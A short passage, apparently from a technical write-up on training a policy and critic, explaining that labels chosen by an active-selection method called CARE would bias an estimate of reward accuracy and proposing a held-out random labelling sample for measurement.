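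The labels that CARE would select don't suit this estimate either. They would mostly cover questions where the reward is probably wrong, which would make accuracy look too low unless the developer corrected for how likely each question was to be chosen. The simplest solution is to set aside a random part of the labelling budget for measurement and never train the policy or the critic on it.
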